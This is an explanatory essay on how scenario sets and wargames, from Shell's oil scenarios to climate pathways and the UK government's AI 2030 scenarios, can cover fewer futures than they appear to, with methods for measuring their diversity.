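# Why AI scenario exercises may cover fewer futures than they appear to, and how to test them

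## Scenario planning and wargames: where they come from and why a set should vary

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict. Planners write a few stories of how events could unfold, called scenarios, and test their plans against each one. Wargames serve the same purpose, but in them people play the actors in a crisis or rivalry, and their moves change what happens next. Armed forces were using wargames long before large companies took up scenario planning in the late 1960s. Governments and research groups now use both to think about advanced artificial intelligence.

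In a hypothetical case, a ministry team drafts a plan to license AI companies. Anyone who wants to train a model above a certain size must apply to a regulator, and inspectors will visit the data centres where the training happens. The team tests the plan against five scenarios, the same number as in the set the UK government published in 2023. In the first, AI progress slows to a crawl. In the second, it continues steadily and the economy booms. In the third, one company pulls far ahead of the rest. In the fourth, an AI system causes a serious accident. In the fifth, the United States and China race for the lead. The plan works in all five, and the team tells its minister that the plan is robust.

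The value of that result depends on what the five stories have in common. Suppose that in all of them the strongest models can only be trained in data centres too large to hide, so the inspectors always know where to go. If someone then finds a way to train an equally strong model on a few racks of ordinary computers, the plan fails, and none of the five tests could have revealed that weakness.

Suppose the plan would fail in 40% of possible futures. If the team had drawn its five scenarios at random from all possible futures, the plan would have had about an 8% chance (0.6^5) of passing all five, so five passes would be decent evidence that it fails less often than that. But if the plan fails only where training becomes cheap, and all five scenarios rule that out, it is certain to pass all five, however likely cheap training is. Nobody draws scenarios at random, so real sets fall somewhere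 in between, and a reader can't tell where from the number of scenarios.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

The word "scenario" came from the film business. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the American military, wrote hypothetical stories about how a nuclear war might start and develop. Spaniol and Rowland (2019) retell the usual account of the name in *Defining scenario*: Hollywood had dropped "scenario" for "screenplay", the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the old word for Kahn's stories, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized making up a story rather than forecasting. There was no series of past nuclear wars to extrapolate from, so a story was about the best anyone could do.

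Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the approach to corporations. According to Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), corporations bought it because their planners had come to suspect that their forecasts merely extended recent performance, and that they had invested millions in futures that would never happen.

Royal Dutch Shell was an early client. Its planning system at the time projected the business six years ahead, assuming more of the same. In 1970 Pierre Wack, an economist in Shell's French company, instead built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether France would liberalise its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce. Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that combining obvious uncertainties in this way "did not help much with decision making". Four world oil scenarios followed in 1971: one free of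 surprises, one with much higher taxes in the producing countries, one with low economic growth, and one with more coal and nuclear power. Shell's top managers could not see what to do with these either.

So Wack's team studied the producing countries one at a time. They concluded that no country had both large reserves and the ability to spend much more oil income. A country with plenty of oil and nothing to spend the money on is better off leaving the oil in the ground, which meant the ever-growing supply in Shell's projections would not appear.

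In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply broke down around 1975, when the price agreement between the companies and the producing states was due for renegotiation. Private business coped with the shortage in A1, governments took over in A2, and in A3 nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed. In the B family there was enough oil. B1 needed ten years of low growth, which no electorate would accept. In B2 everyone cooperated and the world got by. B3 was called the "three miracles" because it required enormous oil finds everywhere at once, producers content to run down their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. The team did not believe in the B family, but wrote it to show managers how much would have to go right for the future they were already planning on.

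War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. Shell's planners had already described a very similar crisis, though they dated it about two years too late. Scenario planning's reputation rests on this success story, which historians and former insiders have since questioned on several grounds.

The highest oil price in Shell's scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel, in the crisis scenario, according to Jefferson (2022) in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, writes that he had privately told the chairman to expect $10 to $12, and that this proved correct. He is recalling that private estimate half a century later, but the $6.15 comes from the scenario book. If he is right, a set of scenarios that ranged from miracles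 to catastrophe still stopped well short of the price oil reached.

Accounts differ on how much the 1972 scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them, and Fosbrook doubts that they changed Shell's operations much at all. But Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, found evidence in Wack's papers that they did influence the company, and in British government archives that they shaped the Heath government's response to the crisis, though Turnbull adds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. Jefferson gives one case in which the early scenario work clearly affected an investment. It encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, which Shell had left by 1981 after deciding that the reactor would never be profitable. Andersson (2021), in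 *Ghost in a Shell*, describes a "mythologization" of scenarios that began with Wack's 1985 articles. The size of the benefit will remain a matter of opinion, because nobody can know how Shell would have handled 1973 without scenarios. The evidence shows at most that some managers had thought about a supply crisis before it happened.

The method spread anyway, but it changed. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, went on to the Global Business Network, a consultancy that taught scenario planning to other large organisations, mainly in the form of the two-by-two matrix. A workshop lists the factors that could shape the future, picks the two that seem most important and uncertain, and gives each two extreme values. Crossing them makes four boxes, and participants write a story for each. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) note in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that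 researchers call this the standard approach, although practitioners interpret it in quite different ways. People often mistake the matrix for Shell's method. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the Shell team, say in *Living in the Futures* that it was never central there. It is more or less the exercise that Wack tried in 1970 and found inadequate.

Shell's team meanwhile cut its sets from six or seven scenarios to three. It found that managers given three would settle on the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 it usually wrote two. By then the Shell process had spread far beyond oil. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report estimating that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from that process.

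### Forecasts, single scenarios and sets

A forecaster predicts one outcome, or assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, and can turn out wrong. In one of Wack's examples, the median of five prominent forecasts from the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack complained that forecasters do well as long as tomorrow resembles today, and so fail just when a warning would be useful.

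Readers easily mistake a single detailed scenario for a forecast. In May 1973 Shell's planners issued a 38-page paper with one scenario, in which the oil market threatened the prosperity of the industrial world. They admitted that it rested on an extreme assumption. They wanted governments to look hard at one dangerous path and the steps along it, and one story was enough for that. But each added detail makes that exact story less likely, and a reader who knows only one path can't compare it with others.

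A scenario set is a group of scenarios that people publish or use together to test a plan against several different futures. Its value lies in the differences between its scenarios, but definitions of "scenario" seldom mention them. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions and counted the recurring words. Of 378 uses, 100 concerned the future or the present, and only 23 concerned scenarios being different from, or alternatives to, one another. This suggests that the field pays less attention to differences between scenarios than to time, though a word count cannot show how people work in practice.

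The usual checklist also deals mostly with single scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, sets out four criteria for one scenario and a fifth for a set. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen given what is known. This is a weaker test than being likely, and Wack, who at first admitted any story that logic could not rule out, ended up with too many to use. A scenario should also be consistent, which rules out a story in which an oil cartel breaks up but its embargo continues. It should be relevant to the decision at hand, so a scenario that serves an energy ministry may be useless to a hospital. Finally, it should be challenging, meaning that it contradicts what the organisation already expects.

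The fifth criterion is that the scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case. A planner can check the first four criteria one story at a time, but has to compare all the stories to check the fifth. A set can therefore pass the first four and still fail the fifth. The ministry's five stories could each be plausible, consistent, relevant and even startling, yet all have the same giant data centres in the background. Published sets in other fields have often had much the same problem.

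### How a tabletop exercise runs

Scenario planners usually explore the future as one team, while wargamers take opposing roles. Avin (2024) points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that these roles let people see what strategies emerge and where cooperation might be possible. A tabletop exercise is a short wargame that participants play by discussing a prepared situation.

A wargame starts with a briefing in which the facilitator describes the opening situation: the date, what AI systems can do by then, who is ahead and what has just gone wrong. Each player or small team then takes a role, such as the US president, the Chinese leadership or the head of an AI company, with its own aims and resources and sometimes with information that the others lack. Play goes in rounds, and a round may stand for several months or a year. The teams bargain and bluff, then commit to moves.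 For example, a company might double its spending on computing power, or a government might propose a treaty or send spies to steal a rival's model.

The facilitator then decides whether the spies succeed, a step called adjudication. They may look up the answer in a set of rules, roll dice against an agreed chance of success, or judge what would probably happen. The result becomes the starting point of the next round. After the last round, the players step out of their roles and discuss why each side acted as it did and which decisions they would now make differently. Organisers generally think the learning happens in this review, because a player in the middle of a crisis sees only one side of it.

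Games differ in how much they rely on rules or judgement. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and its designers gave it a fixed structure at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. Rules make runs easier to compare, but they also build the designers' beliefs about how the world works into every run. A facilitator who decides outcomes by feel also brings in unwritten beliefs.

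Academics, think tanks and small research institutes now run such exercises on AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 for a total of almost 200 hours. The organisers, who work at Wichita State University, Cambridge and the Transformative Futures Institute, among other places, intend the game to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

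### Spread, coverage and fixed assumptions

To say how varied a set is, one has to say varied in what. An axis is an uncertain factor on which each scenario takes a position. Give the ministry two of them, the speed of AI progress and the number of companies at the front, with three positions each. That makes nine possible combinations, and the five stories sit among them like this:

| | One company leads | A few companies lead | Many companies lead |
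|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | | Slowdown | |
| **Steady progress** | Runaway leader | Boom | |
| **Fast progress** | | Accident; US–China race | |

Coverage is the share of possible combinations that a set includes. The accident and the race fall in the same square, so the five scenarios cover four of the nine squares, or 44%. Drawing the table makes it easy to see that the whole right-hand column is empty.

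Spread is how far apart the scenarios lie. One simple measure is the average number of steps between pairs of stories, where a step is a move to a neighbouring position on either axis. The slowdown and the race are two steps apart, the accident and the race are zero steps apart, and the average over the ten pairs is 1.4. A set with one story in each corner and one in the middle would cover five of the nine squares (56%), with an average distance of 2.4.

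Two sets can have the same coverage but different spread. If the ministry moved its accident to a world where one company leads, its set would also cover five squares, the same 56%, but the average distance would rise only to 1.6 because the stories would still be clustered in one part of the table. A set needs both spread and coverage, so from here on "diversity" means the two together, always for a stated list of axes.

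A fixed assumption is something that every scenario in a set, or every run of a wargame, takes as given. The ministry's scenarios all assume that training the strongest models takes a giant data centre. The ministry could write nine scenarios, one for each square, and reach 100% coverage without ever testing its licensing plan against the one development that would break it, which is training those models on ordinary computers. Adding a third axis for this would raise the number of combinations to eighteen. The nine scenarios would then cover half of them, and the original five would cover four, or 22%.

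A fixed assumption can be reasonable, or even correct. In all four of their 1971 scenarios, Shell's planners assumed that the producing governments would raise their taxes on oil at the renegotiation due in 1975. They were right that the producers would want more revenue and get it, but the producers acted before 1975.

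## How scenario sets in other fields came to resemble one another

Shell's four stories from 1971 shared an assumption about taxes because one team wrote all of them. But scenario sets written by different teams in different countries for different clients also resemble one another. Most of the evidence comes from environmental research, where governments, companies and universities have written hundreds of scenarios since the 1990s.

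Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues collected more than 450 scenarios from 1997 to 2011 for *Scenario Archetypes* (2012). They worked on Urban Futures, a British project on whether "sustainable" choices in rebuilding towns would still make sense forty years later. They needed scenarios to test those choices against and hoped to avoid writing another set, so they took an existing framework and checked how many of the other scenarios fitted it.

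### The Global Scenario Group's six types

The framework came from the Global Scenario Group, an international team that the Tellus Institute in Boston and the Stockholm Environment Institute assembled in 1995. In 1997 the Group described three kinds of world, and over the next few years it developed them into six scenarios. The last column gives the number of names that Hunt and colleagues list under each scenario.

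| World | Scenario type | What happens | Names listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Market Forces | Growth and free trade continue, and people trust markets to fix problems | 32 |
| Conventional | Policy Reform | Governments push hard for sustainability, but consumer habits barely change | 29 |
| Great Transitions | New Sustainability Paradigm | People's values change and countries cooperate globally | 19 |
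| Great Transitions | Eco-Communalism | Small, self-reliant communities replace the global economy | 18 |
| Barbarization | Fortress World | Elites retreat into protected enclaves and leave the majority in poverty | 24 |
| Barbarization | Breakdown | Civil order collapses and technology goes backwards | 3 |

The team sorted the scenarios by reading them. It began with matches that earlier reviewers had proposed, then added any scenario whose description and core values seemed close to one of the six types. It placed more than 160 scenarios according to the paper's abstract, or more than 150 according to its conclusions. The researchers took this as support for the framework and called it "most reassuring" that authors using many different methods had arrived at the same few worlds. They recommended that other British projects reuse four of the six types (all but Eco-Communalism and Breakdown).

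The sorting was fairly loose, though. Hunt and colleagues report no scoring rule and no check on whether a second reader would classify the stories the same way. They listed stories that fitted two types under both. Technogarden, in which markets reward green technology, appears under both Policy Reform and Fortress World, although these are supposed to be very different worlds. They also don't report what became of the other 290 or so scenarios, some of which may have fitted no type.

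The number of separate ideas is also smaller than it looks. The lists contain 125 names, so a total above 150 seems to count some stories once for every report that used them. For example, the lists cite twelve reports for World Markets, a story of free trade and consumerism that the reports borrowed from the British government's Foresight programme.

### Did the authors agree, or copy?

Similar scenarios are reassuring only if the teams that wrote them worked independently. If a hundred teams working separately all imagined a fortress world, that would be some reason to take fortress worlds seriously, but if they had all read the same report, their agreement would show only that the report was influential.

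Hunt and colleagues themselves provide considerable evidence of copying. The African Environment Outlook built its scenarios from four of the Group's narratives. Members of the Group worked on the United Nations' Global Environment Outlook. Allen Hammond, whose 1998 book *Which World?* describes three worlds that match the Group's three, was also a member. So was Paul Raskin, the president of Tellus, who in 2005 made the first attempt to map other studies onto the types, for the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed review of the world's ecosystems. Many of the British sets also started from a similar pair of axes, and teams that start from the same axes will end up with similar stories whether or not they have read each other's work.

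The best evidence against copying is a review by Tsuneyuki Morita and others, which Hunt and colleagues summarise. It grouped 124 scenarios from 1980 to 1999 into four categories, three of which correspond to the Group's types. Of these scenarios, 43 were older than the Group's work, so they could not have been copied from it. But they may have had a common source in Shell's process, which had spread far beyond the oil industry by the end of the 1980s.

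*Scenarios in Global Environmental Assessments* (Van Vuuren, Kok and colleagues, 2012) compared a decade of global studies and also found that many of them were based on a limited set of scenario families. The comparison does not settle where this resemblance came from.

To find out whether the sets look alike because authors copied, researchers could trace who worked with whom and who cited whom, then compare sets that had links to the Group with sets that had none. The unlinked sets should fit the six types less well if authors copied, and about equally well if the types reflect real limits on how the future can go. Shared incidental details would also suggest copying, because independent teams might both imagine rich enclaves but would be unlikely to give them the same name and the same border policy. Several people who had never seen the framework could also sort the stories separately,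 with "none of these" as an allowed answer. Hunt and colleagues had no need to do this, since they were looking for a set they could use.

Even teams proven to have worked independently could overlook the same futures, because people read the same news and worry about the same problems. Agreement between teams shows that an idea is easy to think of, but planners most need help with the futures that are harder to think of.

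### What the six types leave out

Hunt and colleagues' version of Morita's results lists 118 scenarios, of which 21 match none of the Group's types. All 21 are optimistic about technology. In 16, information and communication technology makes society more diverse, individualistic and innovative, and in the other five technology solves most of humanity's problems. A 2009 review for Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, found a "Technological Age" type among 35 land-use scenarios that also has no counterpart among the Group's types.

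Hunt and colleagues argued that a separate technology type was probably unnecessary, because technology runs through every scenario and what matters is what drives people to adopt it. This is a fair argument for a project about water pipes and housing, but it leaves out 18% of Morita's scenarios, all of them stories in which technology itself changes the world.

Breakdown is the other sparsely covered scenario, with three of the 125 names. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people would rather not consider such a world, and add that it is hard to test a sustainability measure in a society that has already deteriorated too far. The Group wrote a story for Breakdown but never quantified it. None of these reasons makes collapse impossible, and scenario writers mostly leave it out even though they accept it as plausible.

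In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, describes gathering every image of the future he could find: corporate plans, politicians' speeches, laws, science fiction, opinion polls, the last chapters of books, and his students' ideas. He concluded that nearly all of them fell into four groups. In continued growth, the economy keeps expanding. In collapse, society falls to a lower level of development or dies out. In discipline, people hold back growth to protect resources or values they care about. In transformation, technology or a spiritual change remakes human life.

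Dator set aside two kinds of image, the belief that life will stay much as it is and the belief that the future is in God's hands. Continued growth was by far the most common group, because almost every official statement about the future assumes it. He gives no counts and no rule for sorting the images, so the claim that four groups are enough rests on his judgement. He also writes that all four futures are equally probable in the long run, but a collection of images can't show that, because how many people imagine a future has little to do with how likely it is.

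The four piles are still useful as a check for omissions, which is roughly how Dator uses them. He assigns groups a future they did not choose and has them work out how to live well in it, because most people otherwise assume that whatever is happening now will continue. He distinguishes this from the common practice of writing high, medium and low versions of the same story, such as three rates of economic growth, which by his standard count as one future.

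The futurist Andy Hines, in the blog post *fun with scenario archetypes*, credits Dator's types, and later elaborations by Wendy Schultz, for the archetypes in his own work. Anyone who is taught a list of types and starts from it will write scenarios that fit it, so a later reviewer will find that the types fit well. It is safer to compare the scenarios first and look for types afterwards. Beath (2025) does something similar for strategies to limit global warming, comparing them on seven dimensions, such as economic feasibility, mineral supplies and fairness between regions, to pick contrasting examples.

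### The storylines behind the climate scenarios

Resemblance between scenario sets is separate from variety within each set. Researchers have most closely studied the variety within a set of emissions scenarios published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. The scenarios were based on four storylines: rapid growth in an integrated world (A1), a fragmented world (A2), global cooperation on the environment (B1) and local sustainability (B2). Climate researchers used the scenarios widely for about a decade.

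Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, argue that scenario sets usually go wrong in one of two ways. Either all the scenarios stay close to business as usual, or the set mixes a few cautious scenarios with a few extreme ones more or less at random. Their method starts from a list of variables, each with several possible states, and searches for the scenarios that differ most from one another. They applied it to the IPCC's storylines and found them less diverse than they could have been. On its own this is a mild criticism, because the storylines' writers were not trying to maximise the distance between scenarios, and a set written for its stories will seldom reach the maximum.

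Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, found a more specific gap using a technique called cross-impact balance. Experts first judge, for each pair of factors, whether a given state of one would encourage or discourage each state of the other. Cheap coal, for example, encourages heavy coal use. A computer then adds up the judgements for every possible combination of states. A combination is consistent if each factor is in the state that the others, taken together, favour most.

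The four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, even though it is a standard requirement for scenarios. The set also under-represented very carbon-intensive futures in which coal powers economic growth. Coal-powered growth was a highly consistent combination, so incoherence could not have been the reason for excluding it. Anyone planning for severe warming would have wanted to see such a future.

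### Several routes to the same emissions

The IPCC storylines started with a story about society and arrived at an amount of emissions, which can make it easy to assume that each level of emissions has one story. Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer (2016), in *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios*, worked in the other direction. They varied seven groups of inputs to a computer model of the world economy. Three groups had three settings each (US productivity growth, how quickly other countries catch up, and energy efficiency), and four had two settings each (supplies of coal and unconventional fossil fuels, energy habits, low-carbon technology, and labour market rigidity). Combining every setting gave 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 runs, all without climate policy.

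In 15% of the runs, total emissions rose to a level that would probably warm the world by more than 4°C by the end of the century. The researchers then had an algorithm look for a combination of inputs that mostly led to this result. After each search, they marked the runs with that combination as no longer of interest, so that the algorithm had to find a different explanation the next time.

It found four families, all with plentiful fossil fuels and habits that used a lot of energy. In the first, productivity grew fast in the leading country while others caught up more slowly, and in the second it grew fast everywhere. In the third and fourth it grew at a medium pace, but emissions were still high because low-carbon technology was scarce or energy efficiency stayed poor. Income per person ended up relatively high in the first two families and relatively low in the other two.

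A climate planner whose only high-emissions scenario describes a rich world will assume there is plenty of money for sea walls and air conditioning. Poorer scenarios reach the same warming without that money. A set with only one scenario for each level of warming would hide this difference, however carefully each scenario was written.

Guivarch and colleagues chose the inputs and their settings themselves. They varied the inputs independently, so some of the 432 combinations may be internally inconsistent. They accept this risk because, as they point out, requiring consistency can also remove plausible surprises.

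Their model also had a limit that more runs could not remove. They had set out to explore two combinations of emissions and income that earlier scenarios had neglected. They found seven scenario families that combined low emissions with low incomes in poor countries, but only one that combined high emissions with high incomes there. They attribute this to the model's structure, in which heavy energy use raises energy prices and so slows growth. A world where everyone grows rich on fossil fuels therefore hardly ever appears. All 432 runs kept the link between energy use and growth fixed.

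Earlier climate scenarios also neglected those two corners. The newer framework defines five pathways by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to climate change. Guivarch and colleagues quote its developers, who noticed that older sets repeated the same themes and suspected "a certain lock-in to a particular way of framing environmental scenario analysis". They gave extra space to the pathways that earlier work had skipped, so the field had noticed part of the problem and acted on it.

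### Six global sets that did fairly well

However, in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) used diversity analysis to assess six major global scenario sets and found that they did relatively well.

The result deserves a lot of weight. The study measured diversity directly, whereas Hunt and colleagues had to rely on their reading of the stories, and it covered several sets that researchers and governments use. The favourable verdict also came from a critic of narrow sets, since Henrik Carlsen had led the 2016 paper that found fault with the IPCC's storylines. Scenario writers can evidently produce varied sets, including some of the best-known ones.

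Carlsen and colleagues also warn that a bigger set can cover more of the possible futures, but the extra scenarios may largely repeat what is already there. The ministry's table of nine squares shows this. Four scenarios in the corners cover 44% of the squares and are on average 2.7 steps apart. Adding a fifth in the middle raises coverage to 56% and cuts the average distance to 2.4. Filling all nine squares raises coverage to 100% and cuts the average distance to 2.0. The five extra stories take work to write and read, and four of them are only one step from two of the corner stories.

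The finding also fits better with Hunt and colleagues' than it first seems to. They reproduce a chart, adapted from earlier reviews, that places ten scenario studies on two axes, one running from a global to a regional world and the other from solidarity to self-interest. Ten studies with a scenario in each of the four quadrants would fill 40 places. The chart fills 36, one of them with a question mark, and Shell's 2008 study, which had only two scenarios, accounts for two of the four gaps. Nearly every study therefore covers all four quadrants, so a planner who reads one gets four quite different worlds but finds few new ones in the other nine.

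A diversity score doesn't detect this, because it compares scenarios within a single set, and only on the variables the analysts listed.

### From environmental scenarios to AI

The methods apply to AI with little change. Cross-impact balance and diversity analysis need a list of factors with a few possible states each, and "one leading company, a few, or many" works as well as "cheap coal or expensive coal". The lesson that several routes can lead to the same outcome applies too. The ministry's one accident scenario has fast progress and a few leading companies. A serious accident could also happen if progress were slow, for example because officials had relaxed and cut the inspection budget, and the licensing plan might then fail for different reasons.

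These scenario types do not transfer well to AI. The Global Scenario Group was asking how humanity would share and use up the planet's resources, and its scheme left out stories about transformative technology. Hunt and colleagues did without a technology type because technology is part of every scenario, but that reason fails when the scenarios are about a technology. Breakdown cannot be rare in AI scenarios either, if the people commissioning them are worried about catastrophe. Dator's four futures have a place for both transformative technology and breakdown, so they make a better first check of an AI set, although someone who checks only for those four will miss any future Dator overlooked.

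The good evaluations of the six global sets also don't carry over to AI sets, because they come from a field with decades of practice and models that can turn a story into estimates of carbon dioxide emissions and income per person. No comparable model connects the number of leading AI companies to the chance of an accident, so there are fewer ways to catch an inconsistent story. Many environmental scenarios also look twenty years ahead or more, while an AI scenario may cover only a few years, so events can overtake it before anyone has compared it with other scenarios.

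The corporate evidence is weaker still, because these comparisons include only the company scenarios that businesses chose to publish, such as Shell's from 2008 and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development's from 1997. The scenarios that boards use to decide on investments may be narrower or wider.

The way environmental scenario sets came to resemble one another should worry readers of AI scenarios most, because it doesn't depend on the subject. Members of one group joined the next project, authors borrowed a finished narrative instead of writing their own, and many teams began from much the same two axes. Comparing two AI sets' authors, references and axes, which are usually in the first few pages, is a quick way to find out whether the second set is an independent opinion or repeats the first.

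## How each step of building a scenario set removes possible futures

Copying helps to explain why different teams' scenario sets look alike, but a team that copies nobody will still remove possible futures as it builds its set. The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030 are a good example because the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, published its method as well as its scenarios. GO-Science built the first set in 2023, and its main account of that set is the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025). It published a revised set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026).

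In 2023 the team listed 32 combinations of outcomes. A consistency check left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five. These figures cover only the middle of the process, because the team had already ruled out most possible futures before it made the list.

### The question, the date and the people

The team asked how the most capable general-purpose AI systems might develop by 2030, and what that would mean for the UK. It left new British government action out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against each one. That makes sense, because officials can't test the effect of introducing a licensing law in a scenario that already includes it. But this also omits every future in which the government acts early and changes what follows. In 2026 the team acknowledged one such omission, saying that public distrust could turn out to be among the strongest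 influences on how much people use AI, especially if it pushed the government to intervene, but that intervention was out of scope.

The 2023 team also left out largely benign futures, since most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, so all five worlds were unfavourable. The ministry with the licensing plan could not have used them to test whether its plan would do harm while things were going well. The 2026 set fills this gap with Augmented Growth, in which AI brings an economic boom and people still oversee most tasks.

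Both sets stop at 2030, so the 2023 stories had seven years to diverge and the 2026 stories have four. Slower developments, such as robots taking over manual work on a large scale, appear only in the short notes on 2040 that follow the stories.

Deadlines can also remove futures, because people in a hurry tend to offer the ones they have already thought about. The first team had to finish in time for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. It warned that experts had reviewed the scenarios quickly and that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives. In a companion paper from October 2023, GO-Science thanked its experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines".

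More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the first set. The 2026 acknowledgements list 13 government bodies that took part in the workshops and 16 outside experts. None of the 16 works for a Chinese institution, although in one scenario China is the main supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe. That scenario may still be right, but the list includes nobody who sees Chinese AI companies from the inside.

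The 13 government bodies raise a different problem, because the scenarios will test their own policies. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a review of scenario practice in climate, energy and law, recommends that independent experts design the scenarios, because planners tend to write familiar ones they feel able to handle. Outside experts can also share blind spots if they all talk to each other. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has written its own AI scenarios, consulted the makers of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 story about a race to superhuman AI, and met regularly with other AI scenario writers. This probably improved its scenarios but made them less independent.

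### From 27 uncertainties to 32 combinations

The 2023 team began with 27 uncertainties, from how much autonomy AI systems would have to whether countries would bring their supply chains home. If each had only two possible outcomes, there would be about 134 million combinations (2²⁷). The team grouped the 27 into five broad axes: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then gave each axis two ends, leaving 32 combinations (2⁵).

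Grouping several factors into one axis makes them move together, even if they could vary independently. One end of the access axis had large companies in control, heavy computing requirements and a limited supply of chips. The other had start-ups and freely available models, light computing requirements and plentiful chips. Neither end fits a world in which training is very expensive but a rich company or state gives the model away. The team later found a problem of this kind itself. In 2023 it had treated AI's effect on jobs as part of how widely people use AI, but in 2026 it made job losses a sixth axis, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers.

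GO-Science called using only the two ends of each axis "an unrealistically binary simplification" and said it needed this to reach a manageable number of scenarios. It later restored detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis, but only for the five scenarios that were left. Five axes with five points each make 3,125 combinations, and the 32 that use only the extremes are about 1% of them. The simplification excluded any future with middling progress, some open models and patchy cooperation, though many people would think one quite likely.

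The team also had to decide how extreme to make the ends of each scale. In 2026 it explained that the ends are "not absolute minima or maxima". A score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use. A future in which investment collapsed and progress stopped, or in which people turned against AI and used it less than they do now, would fall below 1. Such futures may be unlikely, but this choice excluded them before anyone could discuss whether they were plausible.

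The ends of an axis can also move between versions without anyone pointing it out. At the cooperative end of the 2023 axis, countries shared resources and aligned their regulations, and there was less conflict. At the same end in 2026, countries agree on shared standards for governing AI, but strategic competition and military AI continue. A treaty that ended the race for advanced AI would have fitted the old axis but lies beyond the end of the new one, so a 5 from 2023 is not equivalent to a 5 from 2026.

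### The consistency check

The team cut 32 combinations to 13 using morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of axis positions and striking out those that seem inconsistent. It asked whether each pair of outcomes from different axes could both be true. Five axes make ten pairs of axes, each with four pairs of outcomes, so there were 40 such questions.

Rejecting one pair of positions removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can be combined in eight ways (2³). Four rejections can be enough to remove 19 combinations and leave exactly 13. Suppose the axes are A to E, and the panel rejects high A with high B, high B with high C, high C with high D, and high D with high E. The 13 combinations that survive are those in which no two neighbouring axes are both high. The methodology chapter gives the totals but not the rejected pairs, so the panel may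 have rejected a different set.

Some of those judgements are simple logic. Two companies can't each have 60% of the same market, now or in ten years. Others are forecasts that seem like logic.

Suppose a panel in 2022 has to judge whether the United States could stop China from buying advanced chips while Chinese companies offer the best free-to-download AI models. The panel rules out the combination. Someone explains that without the chips, Chinese companies will be years behind, and that if they did catch up, their government would be unlikely to let them give the models away. Nobody objects, because in 2022 most informed people would expect the same.

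GO-Science notes, in its account of what changed between the two sets, that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and that China has since taken the lead in downloadable models. American chip controls were in force throughout. A panel in 2025 would readily accept the two positions together because its expectations had changed, although the positions were no more compatible than in 2022. Some of the eight combinations that the 2022 panel rejected could have defeated the ministry's licensing plan, because inspecting data centres at home does nothing about a powerful model that anyone can download from abroad.

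The real scenarios contain a milder version of the same filter. The 2026 team generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more adoption. It added that laws, culture or organisational habits could limit adoption even of more capable AI, but none of its five scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption.

Guivarch and colleagues avoided this filter by keeping every combination in their climate runs. A team that wants fewer combinations can ask for a written reason for each rejection and check whether that reason would have held three years ago. If the reason depends on current prices, on who is currently ahead, or on what a government "would never" do, it is a forecast, and the rejected pair should go back in.

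### The vote and the stories

Experts then voted on the 13 remaining scenarios, and the team used the votes to pick five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Voting works much better for choosing interesting scenarios than for choosing a diverse set, because people vote for individual scenarios and diversity depends on how the scenarios differ from each other.

Suppose that 20 experts choose a set of five scenarios by casting five votes each, and 12 of them have the same five favourites, all about a race between great powers. Each of those scenarios gets at least 12 votes and no other can get more than eight, so the 12 experts choose the entire set. A quiet, cooperative future would be left out even if all eight of the other experts voted for it.

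No scenario in the published 2023 set scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, although half of the 32 original combinations were at the cooperative end. The totals don't show whether the consistency check, the vote or the decision to leave out benign worlds removed those futures. An auditor would need the list of 13 combinations and the votes for each.

Futures that are easier to imagine may also get more votes. When GO-Science asked members of the public to discuss the five scenarios, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. If experts are similar, asking them which futures are interesting will favour the frightening ones.

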